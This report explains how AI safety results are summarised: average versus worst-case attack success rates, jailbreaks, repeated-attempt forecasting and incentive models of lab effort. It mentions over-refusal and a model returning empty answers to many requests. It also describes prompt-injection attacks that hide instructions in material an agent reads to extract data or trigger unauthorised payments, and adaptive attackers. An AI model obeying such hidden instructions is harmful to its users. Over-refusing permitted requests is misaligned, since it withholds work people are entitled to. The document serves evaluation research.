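# Average-case and worst-case safety reporting, and where AI labs invest their safety effort

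## What separates an average from a worst case in a safety report?

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report the safety tests it ran and their results. These cards have grown long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model released under two sets of safeguards, runs past 200 pages and covers topics from biological weapons to the model's own welfare. Many of the results are percentages, each summarizing hundreds or thousands of test conversations, and the same model can look very different depending on whether the card reports the average or the worst case. Average-case reporting means publishing a mean, over a fixed set of test prompts or over ordinary use. Worst-case reporting means publishing the result for the strongest attack, or for the weakest subject area, that testers found.

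Developers have something at stake with each group that reads these numbers. Customers compare models, and Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched a public safety index with the stated aim of helping users and decision-makers choose between them, though it is harder to establish whether many buyers do choose on safety scores. Regulators also read the numbers. Anthropic keeps a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) names California's Office of Emergency Services and the EU AI Office as bodies that could receive fuller reports in private. Developers' reputations are at stake too. They mostly grade their own models, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight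 Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that they have reasons to present those models favourably and to disclose selectively. The same paper discusses an older concern about "safetywashing", in which a company satisfies a formal metric without making anything much safer.

Test results also inform the decision to release, and a bad result can get a model changed before launch. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, had early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in October 2026. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with its outer filters switched off rarely refused requests on one biosecurity test. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request on that test. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused all along, so the change was to an inner layer of defence.

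### Refusals and attacks

The simplest figure in a system card is the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model declines. Artificial Analysis points out that a model that refused everything would get the top score, so testers also measure over-refusal, which is declining or blocking a harmless request. Raising the refusal rate tends to increase over-refusal. When Anthropic set the cybersecurity filters for Claude Fable 5, it chose a wider "safety margin" than for earlier models and accepted that the filters would catch more harmless requests.

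Filters like these are part of a model's safeguards, the measures a developer uses to stop harmful output, which also include refusal training and monitoring. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards were meant to prevent. Some jailbreaks work on one request and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak can be reused on most harmful requests in a domain, though testers disagree about what counts as "most". *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that ranks models by the strength of their safeguards, sets the bar at more than three quarters of the requests. In a trial whose results it published in 2025, Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it drew answers to all ten forbidden questions. Universal jailbreaks get special attention because developers fear that someone will use a model to help build a weapon.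 Anthropic expected in 2025 that such a person would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works only once would not be much use to them.

Red-teaming is testing a system by trying to make it fail as an attacker would. It usually produces an attack success rate, which is the share of attacks, or of targets, on which the attacker succeeds under stated conditions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that despite its name, the rate normally counts goals met rather than successful attacks. One tester can try fifty variants of a harmful request and record a single success if any of them works, while another might try only one variant. Both will publish the result as an "attack success rate", but the two rates shouldn't be compared.

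### One set of results, seven summaries

In an invented example, a developer writes 400 harmful prompts, 100 in each of four categories, and tries three attacks once on every prompt, for a total of 1,200 attempts. Each attack cell shows how many of the 100 prompts the attack succeeded on. The last column shows how many harmful requests of that kind occur in a million ordinary conversations.

| Category | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Prompts that fell to at least one attack | Requests per million conversations |
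|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 700 |
| Fraud | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 200 |
| Hacking | 1 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 75 |
| Biological weapons | 0 | 6 | 30 | 32 | 25 |

In the formulas, *N* is the number of prompts, *M* is the number of attacks, and *x(i,a)* is 1 if attack *a* succeeds on prompt *i* and 0 if it fails. The success rate *r(i)* is the share of the *M* attacks that succeed on prompt *i*, and *r(c)* is the average of *r(i)* within category *c*. The weight *w(c)* is the share of ordinary conversations that contain a harmful request of category *c*, and *p(i)* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds on prompt *i*.

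| Summary | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over prompts | (1/*NM*) Σᵢ Σₐ *x(i,a)* | 5% |
| Mean over ordinary traffic | Σ over categories of *w(c)* × *r(c)* | 0.0024% |
| Weakest category | largest *r(c)* | 12% |
| Strongest attack per prompt | (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxₐ *x(i,a)* | 13% |
| Expected shortfall, worst 10% | average of *r(i)* over the worst 0.1*N* prompts | 40% |
| Success within *k* = 10 attempts, attack C | (1/*N*) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − *p(i)*)ᵏ] | 11% to 53% |
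| Cost to break | smallest cost of any attack whose success reaches a set threshold | 90 dollars, 900 dollars, or none found |

The mean over prompts is 60 successes in 1,200 attempts, or 5%, so the developer could truthfully announce that its safeguards held 95% of the time. But the mean depends on how many prompts the testers wrote for each category. Adding 600 harassment prompts that behave like the first hundred would lower the mean to 3.2% with no change to the model.

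Weighting by ordinary traffic removes that arbitrariness and gives a sensible estimate of how often everyday use goes wrong, but the estimate is tiny almost by construction because nearly all the conversations are harmless. Suppose every harmful request arrives with one of the three attacks, picked at random. A million conversations then contain 24 harmful answers, 14 of them about harassment and three about biological weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that 0.056% of conversation turns potentially breached the harassment policy, while the model failed on about 18% of the harassment prompts in a set that OpenAI had built to be difficult.

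The weakest category, biological weapons, averages 12% across the three attacks and reaches 30% for attack C alone. Real results can follow the same pattern. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found that one model resisted about 96% or more of attempts in every category when the attacks were pooled, but the strongest attack in its weakest category succeeded 27.6% of the time. Calling a category weak requires some caution, though. Chouldechova and colleagues note that nobody calibrates difficulty across subjects, so one category may contain the equivalent of a beginner's exam and another a graduate's.

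Counting the strongest attack per prompt assumes an adversary who tries every available attack on each goal and needs only one to succeed. In the example, at least one attack succeeds on 52 of the 400 prompts, or 13%. An adversary who had to use the same attack on every prompt would pick attack C and succeed on 45, or 11%. The two rates are close because attack C works on most of the prompts that any attack can break. They would differ much more if each attack broke a different set of prompts.

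Expected shortfall, a measure from finance, is the mean result across a given share of cases, counted from the worst. The worst 10% here is 40 prompts, all drawn from the 52 that had at least one success, starting with those that had more than one. These 40 had 48 successes in 120 attempts, or 40%. No single freak result decides this figure, but with only three attempts per prompt, some of the 40 rank among the worst by chance, and a careful tester would want more attempts before publishing.

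Of the summaries listed, only success within *k* attempts cannot be calculated from these results. If all prompts in a category are equally breakable and each attempt is independent, ten tries with attack C would succeed on 53% of prompts overall and on 97% of those about biological weapons. If attack C can only ever break the 45 prompts it broke the first time, ten tries would break no more prompts than one. A single round of testing would give the same results in both cases. Any published rate therefore needs to be accompanied by the number of attempts, as in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company, which gives the chance of a break "within one attempt" for 54 models.

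Cost to break is the least money, time or expert effort that testers spent to find a working attack. Suppose attacks A, B and C cost 10, 90 and 900 dollars to develop. If "working" means success on a twentieth of the prompts in some category, attack B is the cheapest that qualifies, and the model costs 90 dollars to break. If it means success on a quarter of the prompts, only attack C qualifies, and the cost is 900 dollars. At FAR.AI's threshold of three quarters, none of the attacks qualifies on a single try, and the developer can report that it found no universal jailbreak.

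### The worst that anyone found

All the worst-case summaries above cover only the attacks that testers tried, which are a small part of the attacks that exist. On any set of prompts, the strongest attack tried can succeed no more often than the strongest that exists. The weakest-category figure and expected shortfall average over the attacks tried, so they are no higher than the success rate of the strongest attack tried on the same prompts. A published worst case is therefore a lower bound on how vulnerable the model is. A fourth attack that the invented developer never thought of might succeed on every prompt in the set.

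How close the bound is to the true value depends on how hard people searched. Two developers with identical models could publish 5% and 50% if the first stopped searching after an afternoon. A report that no universal jailbreak was found therefore means little unless it also states how much effort went into the search. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1, and added that one outside team had worked for roughly 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests trying to find one. FAR.AI estimated that for the two strongest models it tested, an attacker using its toolkit would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. It added that this did not certify the models as safe, since it had tested a representative set of attacks and deliberately held some back.

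A worst-case figure is a lower bound on the true worst case only if the recorded successes are real, and in most large tests another AI model does the grading. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected reported rate as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the grader recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. If α is zero and FPR is 2%, a model that nobody has broken will have an expected attack success rate of 2%. Reporting the worst cell of a large table adds to the problem, because that cell is often the one where the grader erred most. A worst-case figure can therefore leave out untested attacks and still overstate the danger from the tested ones.

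### Two meanings of "tail"

A tail failure is one that is rare in ordinary testing but severe, or one that someone can easily find by looking for it. An average fails to show these two properties for different reasons.

Some failures are rare because few people ask about the subject. In the invented example, only 25 conversations in a million touch on biological weapons, so even a high failure rate there barely changes the average across all traffic, however harmful a single answer might be. The developer can deal with this using ordinary statistics, by collecting more conversations, writing more prompts on the subject, or giving those failures extra weight. Halving the failure rate would roughly halve the expected harm.

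Other failures are rare only under random testing. If one phrasing in a million defeats a model's safeguards, a test of 10,000 randomly chosen phrasings has about a 1% chance of including one that works. But attackers don't choose at random. They read the refusals, adjust, and borrow from each other, and once somebody posts the phrasing online, everyone who reads the post can defeat the safeguards at will. The one-in-a-million frequency is still correct for random phrasings, but it doesn't predict how often attackers will succeed. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks accounts for this with a "discoverability" score. A technique that is already public gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work to find gets zero. A jailbreak could go from the bottom of that scale to the top in a day without any change to the model. More random sampling is a poor defence against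 such failures, because finding them takes people or programs that search deliberately.

A developer has a limited number of such people. On the traffic average in the example, eliminating every harassment failure would remove 14 of the 24 harmful answers per million conversations, and eliminating every biological weapons failure would remove three. A team judged on that average has an obvious reason to start with harassment. But real developers may run worst-case tests in private and act on the results whatever they publish. The choice of headline figure would then matter to readers of the card but hardly affect the model's safety. The question is whether publishing averages causes developers to neglect tail failures that worst-case reporting would expose.

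## How much can an average hide?

An average failure rate measures how often a single attempt gets a model to fail. Attackers can usually try again, and how much that helps them depends on whether the model is slightly weak on every prompt or very weak on a few.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose a single attempt on some prompt succeeds with probability *p*. If *k* attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. When *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and nearly 100% after 1,000.

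Suppose two models both fail on 1% of single attack attempts. On the first model, each attempt on any prompt has a 1% chance of succeeding. On the second, attacks always succeed on one prompt in a hundred and never on the other 99. A test with one attempt per prompt would score both models at about 1%. After 100 attempts per prompt, attackers would have succeeded on about 63% of prompts on the first model but still only 1% on the second.

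Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. The share of prompts that break within *k* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ over all the prompts, where *p* is a prompt's chance of breaking on a single attempt. Doubling *p* less than doubles that expression, so for a given single-attempt average, any unevenness between prompts lowers the result. The share is therefore highest when all prompts are equally likely to break, and it can't fall below the single-attempt average. If a developer publishes only a 1% single-attempt average, the share of prompts that break within 100 attempts could be anywhere from 1% to 63%.

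The patchy model isn't necessarily safer, since it fails on its bad prompts the first time anyone tries them, and those prompts might all concern biological weapons. But its developer can find them by testing each prompt once, whereas the even model has no particular bad prompts to find.

### What the Claude Opus 4.5 figures measured

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published a chart of attack success rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) transcribed the values as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. The rates come from a Gray Swan test of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads to make it act against its user. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* also attributes the figures to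 Gray Swan's benchmark. VentureBeat mistakenly presented them as coding results.

According to the model's system card, the benchmark covers agents that use tools, and the attackers' goals include extracting confidential information and triggering unauthorised payments. The 63.0% probably covers more than hidden instructions, because one version of the benchmark adds attacks directly from the user. In the card for the next model, Opus 4.6, Anthropic put Opus 4.5 at 16.5% after 100 attempts on hidden instructions alone. Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected some grading errors by then, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

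The coding results come from a different test, which used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that adapted its attempts as it went. When Opus 4.5 used extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before acting, Shade succeeded on 0.3% of single attempts and reached 10.0% of its goals within 200 attempts. Without extended thinking, the rates were 0.7% and 17.5%.

If every target in the chart had been equally weak, a success rate of 4.7% on one attempt would imply about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The reported 33.6% after ten is close to the 38% ceiling, but the reported 63.0% after 100 is far below 99%. This suggests that some targets were weaker than others, a difference that shows mainly at high attempt counts, when attackers have already broken most of the weaker ones. A crude split nearly reproduces all three figures: if 37% of the targets never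 broke and each attempt on the rest succeeded 7.5% of the time, the rates would be about 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Other mixtures would fit too, because three figures aren't enough to determine the true distribution.

This unevenness does little to reassure somebody building a product on the model. Willison pointed out that one attempt in 20 still worked and that ten attempts raised the chance of at least one success to one in three. He concluded that developers should design applications assuming that a motivated attacker will find a way to trick the model.

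Anthropic's figures for agents that browse the web show much patchier weakness. In a test with ten attempts at each of 389 scenarios, 6.40% of the attempts on Opus 4.5 with extended thinking succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 18.77% of the scenarios. The scenario figure would have been about 48% if the model had been equally weak in every scenario, and 6.4% if the successes had been concentrated in as few scenarios as possible. Publishing both rates lets readers quickly check how patchy a model's weakness is, and requires no extra testing.

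Newer models do much better on tests of this kind. By July 2026 Anthropic had retired the older Gray Swan benchmark because its models scored too close to perfect to be distinguished. The replacement contains 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. On it, Claude Opus 5 failed 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.1% and 20.0% of the time. If every attempt against a given model had been equally likely to succeed, the rates within 15 attempts would have been about 3% and 38%.

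### When the attacker learns

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success, *p*. But an adaptive attacker uses each refusal to change the next attempt, so the chance can vary. If *h(j)* is the chance that attempt *j* succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed, the chance of success within *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *h(1)*)(1 − *h(2)*)…(1 − *h(k)*).

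If the attacker learns from its failures, *h(j)* rises. But averaging over many targets tends to pull *h(j)* down, because the targets that have survived 50 attempts are mostly the hard ones. A published curve shows only the net effect, so the gap between 63.0% and 99% is an imperfect measure of how much the targets differ in vulnerability. An attacker that learned quickly could have produced the same curve against targets that differed even more.

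Attempts can also depend on each other because they use the same ideas. If 100 attempts are variations on a few techniques, the failure of one makes the others more likely to fail, so the 100 may be equivalent to only ten or so independent attempts. Gray Swan built its older benchmark from attacks that people had already found to work on several models. Some of the 37% of targets that withstood those attacks might have failed against one that was not in the benchmark.

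Some automated attackers quickly become less productive. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* recorded which of up to three rounds of refinement gave an attacking model its first success. The first round produced 247 of 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1.

A model that never fails in one test can fail often against a stronger attacker. In Anthropic's tests of agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard, Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had a 0.0% failure rate even after 200 adaptive attempts per goal. Anthropic then worked with Gray Swan to obtain a stronger version of the attacker, which succeeded against the same model on 28.0% of single attempts and on 78.6% of goals within 200 attempts. (The published 200-attempt percentages are all multiples of one fourteenth, so there may have been only 14 goals.) No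 statistical method could have predicted this from the earlier results, in which every observed success rate was zero. Anthropic adds that the test gave the attacker unusually favourable conditions and that success rates in real use would probably be lower.

### Forecasting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Where attempts are close to independent, as when a program retries random variations of a prompt, testers can forecast the later part of the curve without running those attempts. The obvious method, which is to make 100 attempts on each prompt and use the share that succeed as *p* in the formula, is unreliable for prompts that rarely break. If the true *p* is 0.5%, there's a 61% chance that all 100 attempts fail. The tester will then record a *p* of zero and forecast that the prompt will never break, even though 1,000 attempts would break it more than 99% of the time.

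*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how *p* varies across the set of prompts. It assumes that *p* follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The density is proportional to *p*^(α−1) × (1 − *p*)^(β−1), and the mean is α/(α + β). A small α means that many prompts have a *p* very close to zero. Testers make *n* attempts per prompt, count the successes on each, and choose the α and β that make those counts most likely. A prompt with no successes then counts as evidence that *p* is low, rather than proof that it is zero.

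Averaging (1 − *p*)ᵏ over the fitted distribution gives the share of prompts still unbroken after *k* attempts:

Γ(α+β) Γ(β+*k*) / [Γ(β) Γ(α+β+*k*)] ≈ *C* × *k*^(−α)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole, and *C* is the constant Γ(α+β)/Γ(β). The approximation on the right, which holds for large *k*, is a power law. Every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the unbroken share by the same factor, 10^(−α). In the version that usually performed best, the forecast starts from the share that actually survived *n* attempts and multiplies it by (*n*/*k*)^α. If 40% of prompts survive 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16% should survive 1,000. If α is 1, only 4% should. (Feng and colleagues remark at one point that a small α means fast-growing risk, but their formula implies the opposite.)

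The test covered 159 harmful prompts and all 12 combinations of three automated attacks, two target models and two AI judges. The method used 100 attempts per prompt to forecast the attack success rate within 1,000 attempts. Its forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. Its largest error was about six points, when it forecast 82.5% and the actual rate was 88.6%.

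The conditions were fairly easy, though. The targets were Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, which are small and now old, and the actual success rate within 1,000 attempts was above 70% in all 12 combinations. It isn't clear that the method would do as well on a model where nearly all of the first 100 attempts fail, which is the case where a forecast would be most useful.

The same experiments show that single-attempt success rates can rank attacks in the wrong order. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth.

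Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low. An argument in Biroli's *Escaping Alignment* (2026) might explain this. Biroli disputes the power law and holds that *p* follows a log-normal distribution across prompts, meaning that the logarithm of *p* follows a bell curve. A log-normal distribution has far fewer prompts with a *p* extremely close to zero than the power law implies. The unbroken share then falls faster than any fixed power of *k*, so a power law fitted to the first hundred attempts will understate the risk at ten thousand.

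The two theories make similar predictions over small increases in attempts, so both could pass a test that stops at 1,000. The share of prompts that survived 100 attempts was 40%. With a fixed exponent of 0.4, that share falls to 16% at 1,000 attempts and 6% at 10,000. If the exponent instead rises to 0.5 over the first tenfold increase and 0.6 over the next, the figures are 13% and 3%.

Biroli also challenges a finding by Halder and colleagues (2026) that success eventually switches from a power law to exponential growth, attributing the switch to the limited number of prompts in the tests. Once only the hardest prompt in a set is left, the rest of the curve is that prompt's own (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which is exponential whatever the wider distribution. Biroli tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, fitting predictions on up to 100 variations per prompt and checking them at 10,000.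 Biroli's theory excludes attackers that refine their attempts step by step, as does Feng and colleagues' assumption that attempts are independent.

Neither distribution fits the Opus 4.5 chart. A Beta distribution that matches the 4.7% and 33.6% rates would put the rate after 100 attempts at about 85%, and a log-normal one at about 90%, but the reported rate is 63.0%. Both distributions assume that every prompt breaks eventually, while the chart looks more like a mixture that includes some targets Gray Swan's attacks couldn't break at all. A forecast from either distribution would have overstated the risk from those attacks and would not have applied to better ones.

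### Harm behind a refusal

A model can also refuse a prompt in a test while having a substantial chance of complying with the same prompt. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Testers sometimes make the model pick the most likely token at every step, called greedy decoding, and grade the single answer it produces. In ordinary use, models usually pick tokens with some randomness, so a user who sends the same prompt may get a different answer.

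Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, measured what such a test misses. For each prompt, they built a tree of likely continuations, used an AI judge to label the end of each branch as harmful or safe, and added up the probabilities of the harmful branches. Because they left out unlikely branches to keep the tree manageable, the total is a lower bound on the chance of a harmful answer within the length they examined, provided the judge's labels are correct.

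They applied this to four open models and 100 harmful requests. All four had an attack success rate of 0% under greedy decoding. The hidden harmful probability was 0.004 for two Qwen models and 0.211 for Mistral 7B, about fifty times as high. If the probability on a given prompt were 0.211, someone who just kept repeating it would need about five tries on average to get a harmful answer.

The researchers then wrapped the requests in 18 known jailbreak templates and counted a request as broken if any template ever worked. The attack success rate was 100% for three of the four models, so the standard measure again couldn't separate them. The highest probability of a harmful response across the templates was about 0.91 for each Qwen model and 0.78 for Mistral. Mistral had looked far worse than the Qwen models on plain requests, but it looked somewhat better under attack.

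These are small models. The method also needs access to token probabilities, so outsiders can run it on open models, but only the developer could run it on most closed ones. A developer could use it to learn which of its clean results are fragile before deciding where to assign its red-teamers.

### Differences between subjects

The gaps between subjects are large even on recent models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* covers 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and 55 subcategories. It compares three Claude models by pooling results from two families of attack that were used on all three.

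| Model | Average | Worst category | Worst subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.76% | Child safety, 10.78% | Phishing and ransomware, 26.7% |
| Fable 5 | 2.72% | Child safety, 5.15% | Misinformation, 21.7% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.19% | Criminal and economic, 13.52% | Psychological manipulation, 45.6% |

For each model, the rate in the worst subcategory is about five to eight times the average. Chance tends to inflate the highest of 55 rates, but it can't account for most of the gap. Even the smallest subcategory contains 28 requests, or 56 attempts across the two attack families, and a rate of 45.6% on 56 attempts would have a standard error of about seven percentage points.

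The models also fail in different categories. Opus 4.8 failed on 21.9% of exploit-development attempts, while neither Fable model failed on any. Fable 5 had the best average but was the worst of the three on misinformation. The average can also move in the opposite direction from a category that people care about. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the average tripled, while the success rate of the strongest attack on child-safety requests fell from 10.17% to 5.49%.

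Fable 5's average is also low because the model returned an empty response to 44% of the attempts, against 9% for Opus 4.8, which the headline figure doesn't show. Among the attempts each model answered, the strongest attack succeeded about equally often, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. A customer might reasonably count an empty response as safe behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model would resist attacks when it does answer.

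These results leave out the filters and monitoring used in real products, so actual rates should be lower. The Fable 5.1 tests also used a newer attacking model, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. Neither problem explains much of the difference in rates between subjects within one model.

### When the average is the right number

The average is the correct figure when each person asks only once. If a million users each send one harmful request, the even model and the patchy model from the start of this section will each produce about 10,000 failures, because the expected number depends only on the mean of *p*, not on how *p* varies between prompts. Expected harm can then be calculated without an attempt curve, by multiplying the number of requests, the failure rate and the severity of a failure for each kind of request, and adding up the results.

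VentureBeat contrasts a phishing campaign that reaches millions of users once each with a state-backed attacker who tries thousands of variations on one target. A single-attempt average fits the phishing campaign only if the attacker hasn't tested the attack beforehand. Someone who tests 100 hidden instructions in private and puts the best one on a public web page has made 100 attempts before the first victim arrives. Anthropic notes in the Opus 4.5 card that one such page could compromise any agent that processes it.

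The frequencies in that sum should come from ordinary traffic, as in OpenAI's estimates. The sum also needs severities, but a plain failure rate counts every failure equally. The invented developer's million conversations contained 14 harmful answers about harassment and three about biological weapons. If an answer about biological weapons does five times as much harm as one about harassment, the three do more harm in total than the 14. Few people would put the ratio that low, so a developer that wants its average to track harm has to choose severity weights and publish them.

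## How would a developer divide its effort under each kind of score?

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a worker who has several tasks and an employer who can measure some of them better than others. In their model, rewarding one task draws effort away from the rest whenever the tasks compete for the worker's time. A developer that publishes an average is in a similar position, because readers reward it for one number and its red-teamers can work on only so many problems at once.

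### Tasks that compete for attention

Holmstrom and Milgrom's best-known example is a teacher. Standardised tests measure basic skills fairly well, but not curiosity or creative thinking. Supporters of bonuses for test results expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drop whatever the tests don't measure. Which effect matters more depends on how the two kinds of teaching interact.

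In the model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, at a personal cost. The employer observes noisy measurements and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus per unit of measured performance. If the employer can measure task 1 but not task 2, the best bonus for task 1 is:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much work on one task makes the other more tiring. The worker's dislike of risk is *r*, and σ₁² is the noise in the measurement.

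Suppose B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ are all 1 and the measurement is perfect, so the denominator is 1. If the tasks don't interact (C₁₂ = 0), the best bonus is 1, the full value of the work. If they compete (C₁₂ = 0.5), it falls to 0.5, and if work on one makes the other easier (C₁₂ = −0.5), it rises to 1.5. If the tasks compete and the unmeasured one is worth 3 (B₂ = 3), the best bonus is −0.5, which means the employer would do better to discourage the measured task than to reward it.

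Holmstrom and Milgrom use a similar argument to explain why contracts for remodelling a house seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common. The homeowner can measure punctuality but not courtesy or attention to detail. If these unmeasured qualities are essential and every hour spent on punctuality is an hour taken from them, the best contract pays a flat fee. By analogy, publishing no safety score could be better than publishing an average if tail failures matter enough and nobody can measure them. But the argument assumes that the builder will do a reasonable amount of good work for a flat fee, so the analogy requires a developer that would do some safety work without a score.

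*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applied the model to the rewards that designers give AI systems. A robot rewarded only for fetching coffee, for example, must also avoid hurting anyone in the break room, which earns it no reward. Applying the model to the companies that build AI requires a theory of how they respond to published scores.

### Choosing the weights in a score

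*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) models how a lab responds to an AI benchmark, a standard set of test questions. The benchmark's designer publishes a score that is a weighted sum of the results on each question, and the lab then decides how to improve its AI system.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | The lab's effort on each activity, such as collecting more training examples |
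| y | The result on each benchmark item, equal to Aa plus noise |
| A | How much each activity improves each item |
| C | The cost of effort, including how far the activities compete with each other |
| Σ | The size of the noise in each item, and how far the items' noise moves together |
| v | The weight of each item in the published score |
| w | The value to society of improvement on each item |
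| r | The lab's dislike of risk |
| M | AC⁻¹Aᵀ, or "improvability": how much a weight on one item ends up improving each of the items |

The lab wants a high expected score, vᵀAa. Against that it sets the cost of its effort and a penalty for the risk that the score will come out badly by chance, so it maximises:

vᵀAa − ½aᵀCa − (r/2)vᵀΣv

Setting the derivative with respect to *a* to zero gives Aᵀv − Ca = 0, and therefore:

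a* = C⁻¹Aᵀv

The lab works hardest on activities that use few resources and improve heavily weighted items. *C* represents competition between tasks. Suppose there are two items, and each has its own activity that improves it by one point per unit of effort. Let *C* have 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. With weights of 1 and 1, the lab puts 0.67 units of effort into each activity. If the designer raises the first weight to 1.5, the lab's effort on the first item doubles to 1.33 and its effort on the second halves to 0.33, even though the second weight hasn't changed.

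The designer can anticipate this response. Substituting a* into the model gives expected results of Mv and an effort cost of ½vᵀMv. The designer wants the value to society of those results, minus the cost of the effort and the lab's risk penalty:

wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − (r/2)vᵀΣv

Setting the derivative with respect to *v* to zero gives Mw = (M + rΣ)v, so the best weights are:

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

If there were no noise and every item could be improved, this would reduce to v* = w, and each item's weight would be its value to society. A plain average weights every item equally, so it would then be right only if every item were equally valuable.

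For a single item with improvability *x* and noise *s*, the best weight is xw/(x + rs). If *w*, *x* and *r* are all 1, the best weight is 1/1.1, or 0.91, when the noise is 0.1, and 1/5, or 0.20, when the noise is 4. A noisy measure gets less weight because it exposes the lab to more luck for the same amount of useful work. At any given weight, though, the lab works as hard for a noisy score as for a precise one, because more effort wouldn't make the result less random. Noise doesn't appear in the formula for a*, so it lowers effort only if the designer lowers the weight in response.

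This matters for worst-case reporting because the strongest attack testers find depends partly on who searched and whether they got lucky. If two equally good red teams would often get very different results for the same model, then under the formula their findings should get a modest weight, even when the failures are very harmful, though a high enough *w* can outweigh the noise. A failure with noise of 4 would need to matter about 4.5 times as much as one with noise of 0.1 to get the same weight.

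Haupt and colleagues also estimated these quantities for a set of established capability benchmarks. For half of the items, the cheapest way to improve performance was to fine-tune the model on example answers, at a median cost of $8,500. For another 14%, it was more pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, at a median of $250,000. A lab scored with equal weights would therefore favour whatever it can fix with fine-tuning. They also found more noise in benchmarks whose wrong answers were designed to fool weak models. One of these, HellaSwag, had about three times the noise of the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU after adjusting for difficulty.

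These estimates illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence about safety. They come from models with 4 billion and 410 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. The noise is variation between training runs rather than between attackers. The value placed on each item reflects what workers want from AI and leaves out harm to third parties. The estimates also don't show whether tail failures are among the items that take a lot of effort to improve.

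The formula for v* covers only weighted sums, so it also can't be used to choose between an average and a worst case. A weakest-category score puts all its weight on whichever category is currently worst, and that weight moves when another category becomes the worst.

### Two domains and six units of effort

Suppose a developer has six units of effort to divide between two domains of harmful requests, a common one with 99% of the test prompts and a rare one with the other 1%. In each domain, the failure rate is 10% × e^(−effort), so the first unit of effort cuts it from 10% to 3.7% and the second cuts it to 1.4%.

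Under an average score, the developer minimises 0.99 times the common failure rate plus 0.01 times the rare one. It should keep moving effort until one more unit would remove equally many test failures in either domain. That happens when:

0.99 × e^(−common effort) = 0.01 × e^(−rare effort)

Taking logarithms, we find that the common domain should get about 4.60 (ln 99) more units than the rare one. The total is six units, so the common domain gets 5.30 and the rare one gets 0.70.

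Under a weakest-domain score, only the higher of the two failure rates counts. Extra effort on the better domain doesn't improve the score, so the developer moves effort to the worse one until the rates are equal, which happens when each domain gets three units of effort.

| Score | Effort, common | Effort, rare | Failures, common | Failures, rare | Average over prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
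| Average | 5.30 | 0.70 | 0.05% | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| Weakest domain | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

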